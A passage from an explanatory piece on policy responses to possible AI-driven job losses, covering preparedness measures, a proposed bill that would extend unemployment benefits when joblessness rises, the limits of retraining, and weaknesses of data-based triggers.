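Governments can't wait for all of this evidence. Lund and colleagues argue that policy should aim for preparedness instead of prediction. They propose some measures worth having under any forecast and others that start automatically when a chosen indicator passes a threshold. GovAI warns that overreacting to fears of job loss could waste money, while preparing too little could leave workers without support.

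A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Congress could pass it without agreeing on whether AI will cause mass unemployment, because the extra benefits would cost nothing if the rate never jumped. The benefits would also help people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

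Retraining depends more on accurate forecasts for specific occupations than cash support or help with job searches does. A programme that turns receptionists into nurses succeeds only if hospitals continue to need nurses, and Chandar writes that economists don't know which jobs will have growing demand.

Triggers need good current data even if they don't need a forecast. Wyden's trigger would respond to a wave of layoffs but might never respond to a slow fall in hiring, which can leave the unemployment rate almost unchanged. Even if it did, graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. A trigger based on hiring of young workers would be better targeted, but if it relied on a survey that reaches 40 young developers a month, it would often go off by chance.
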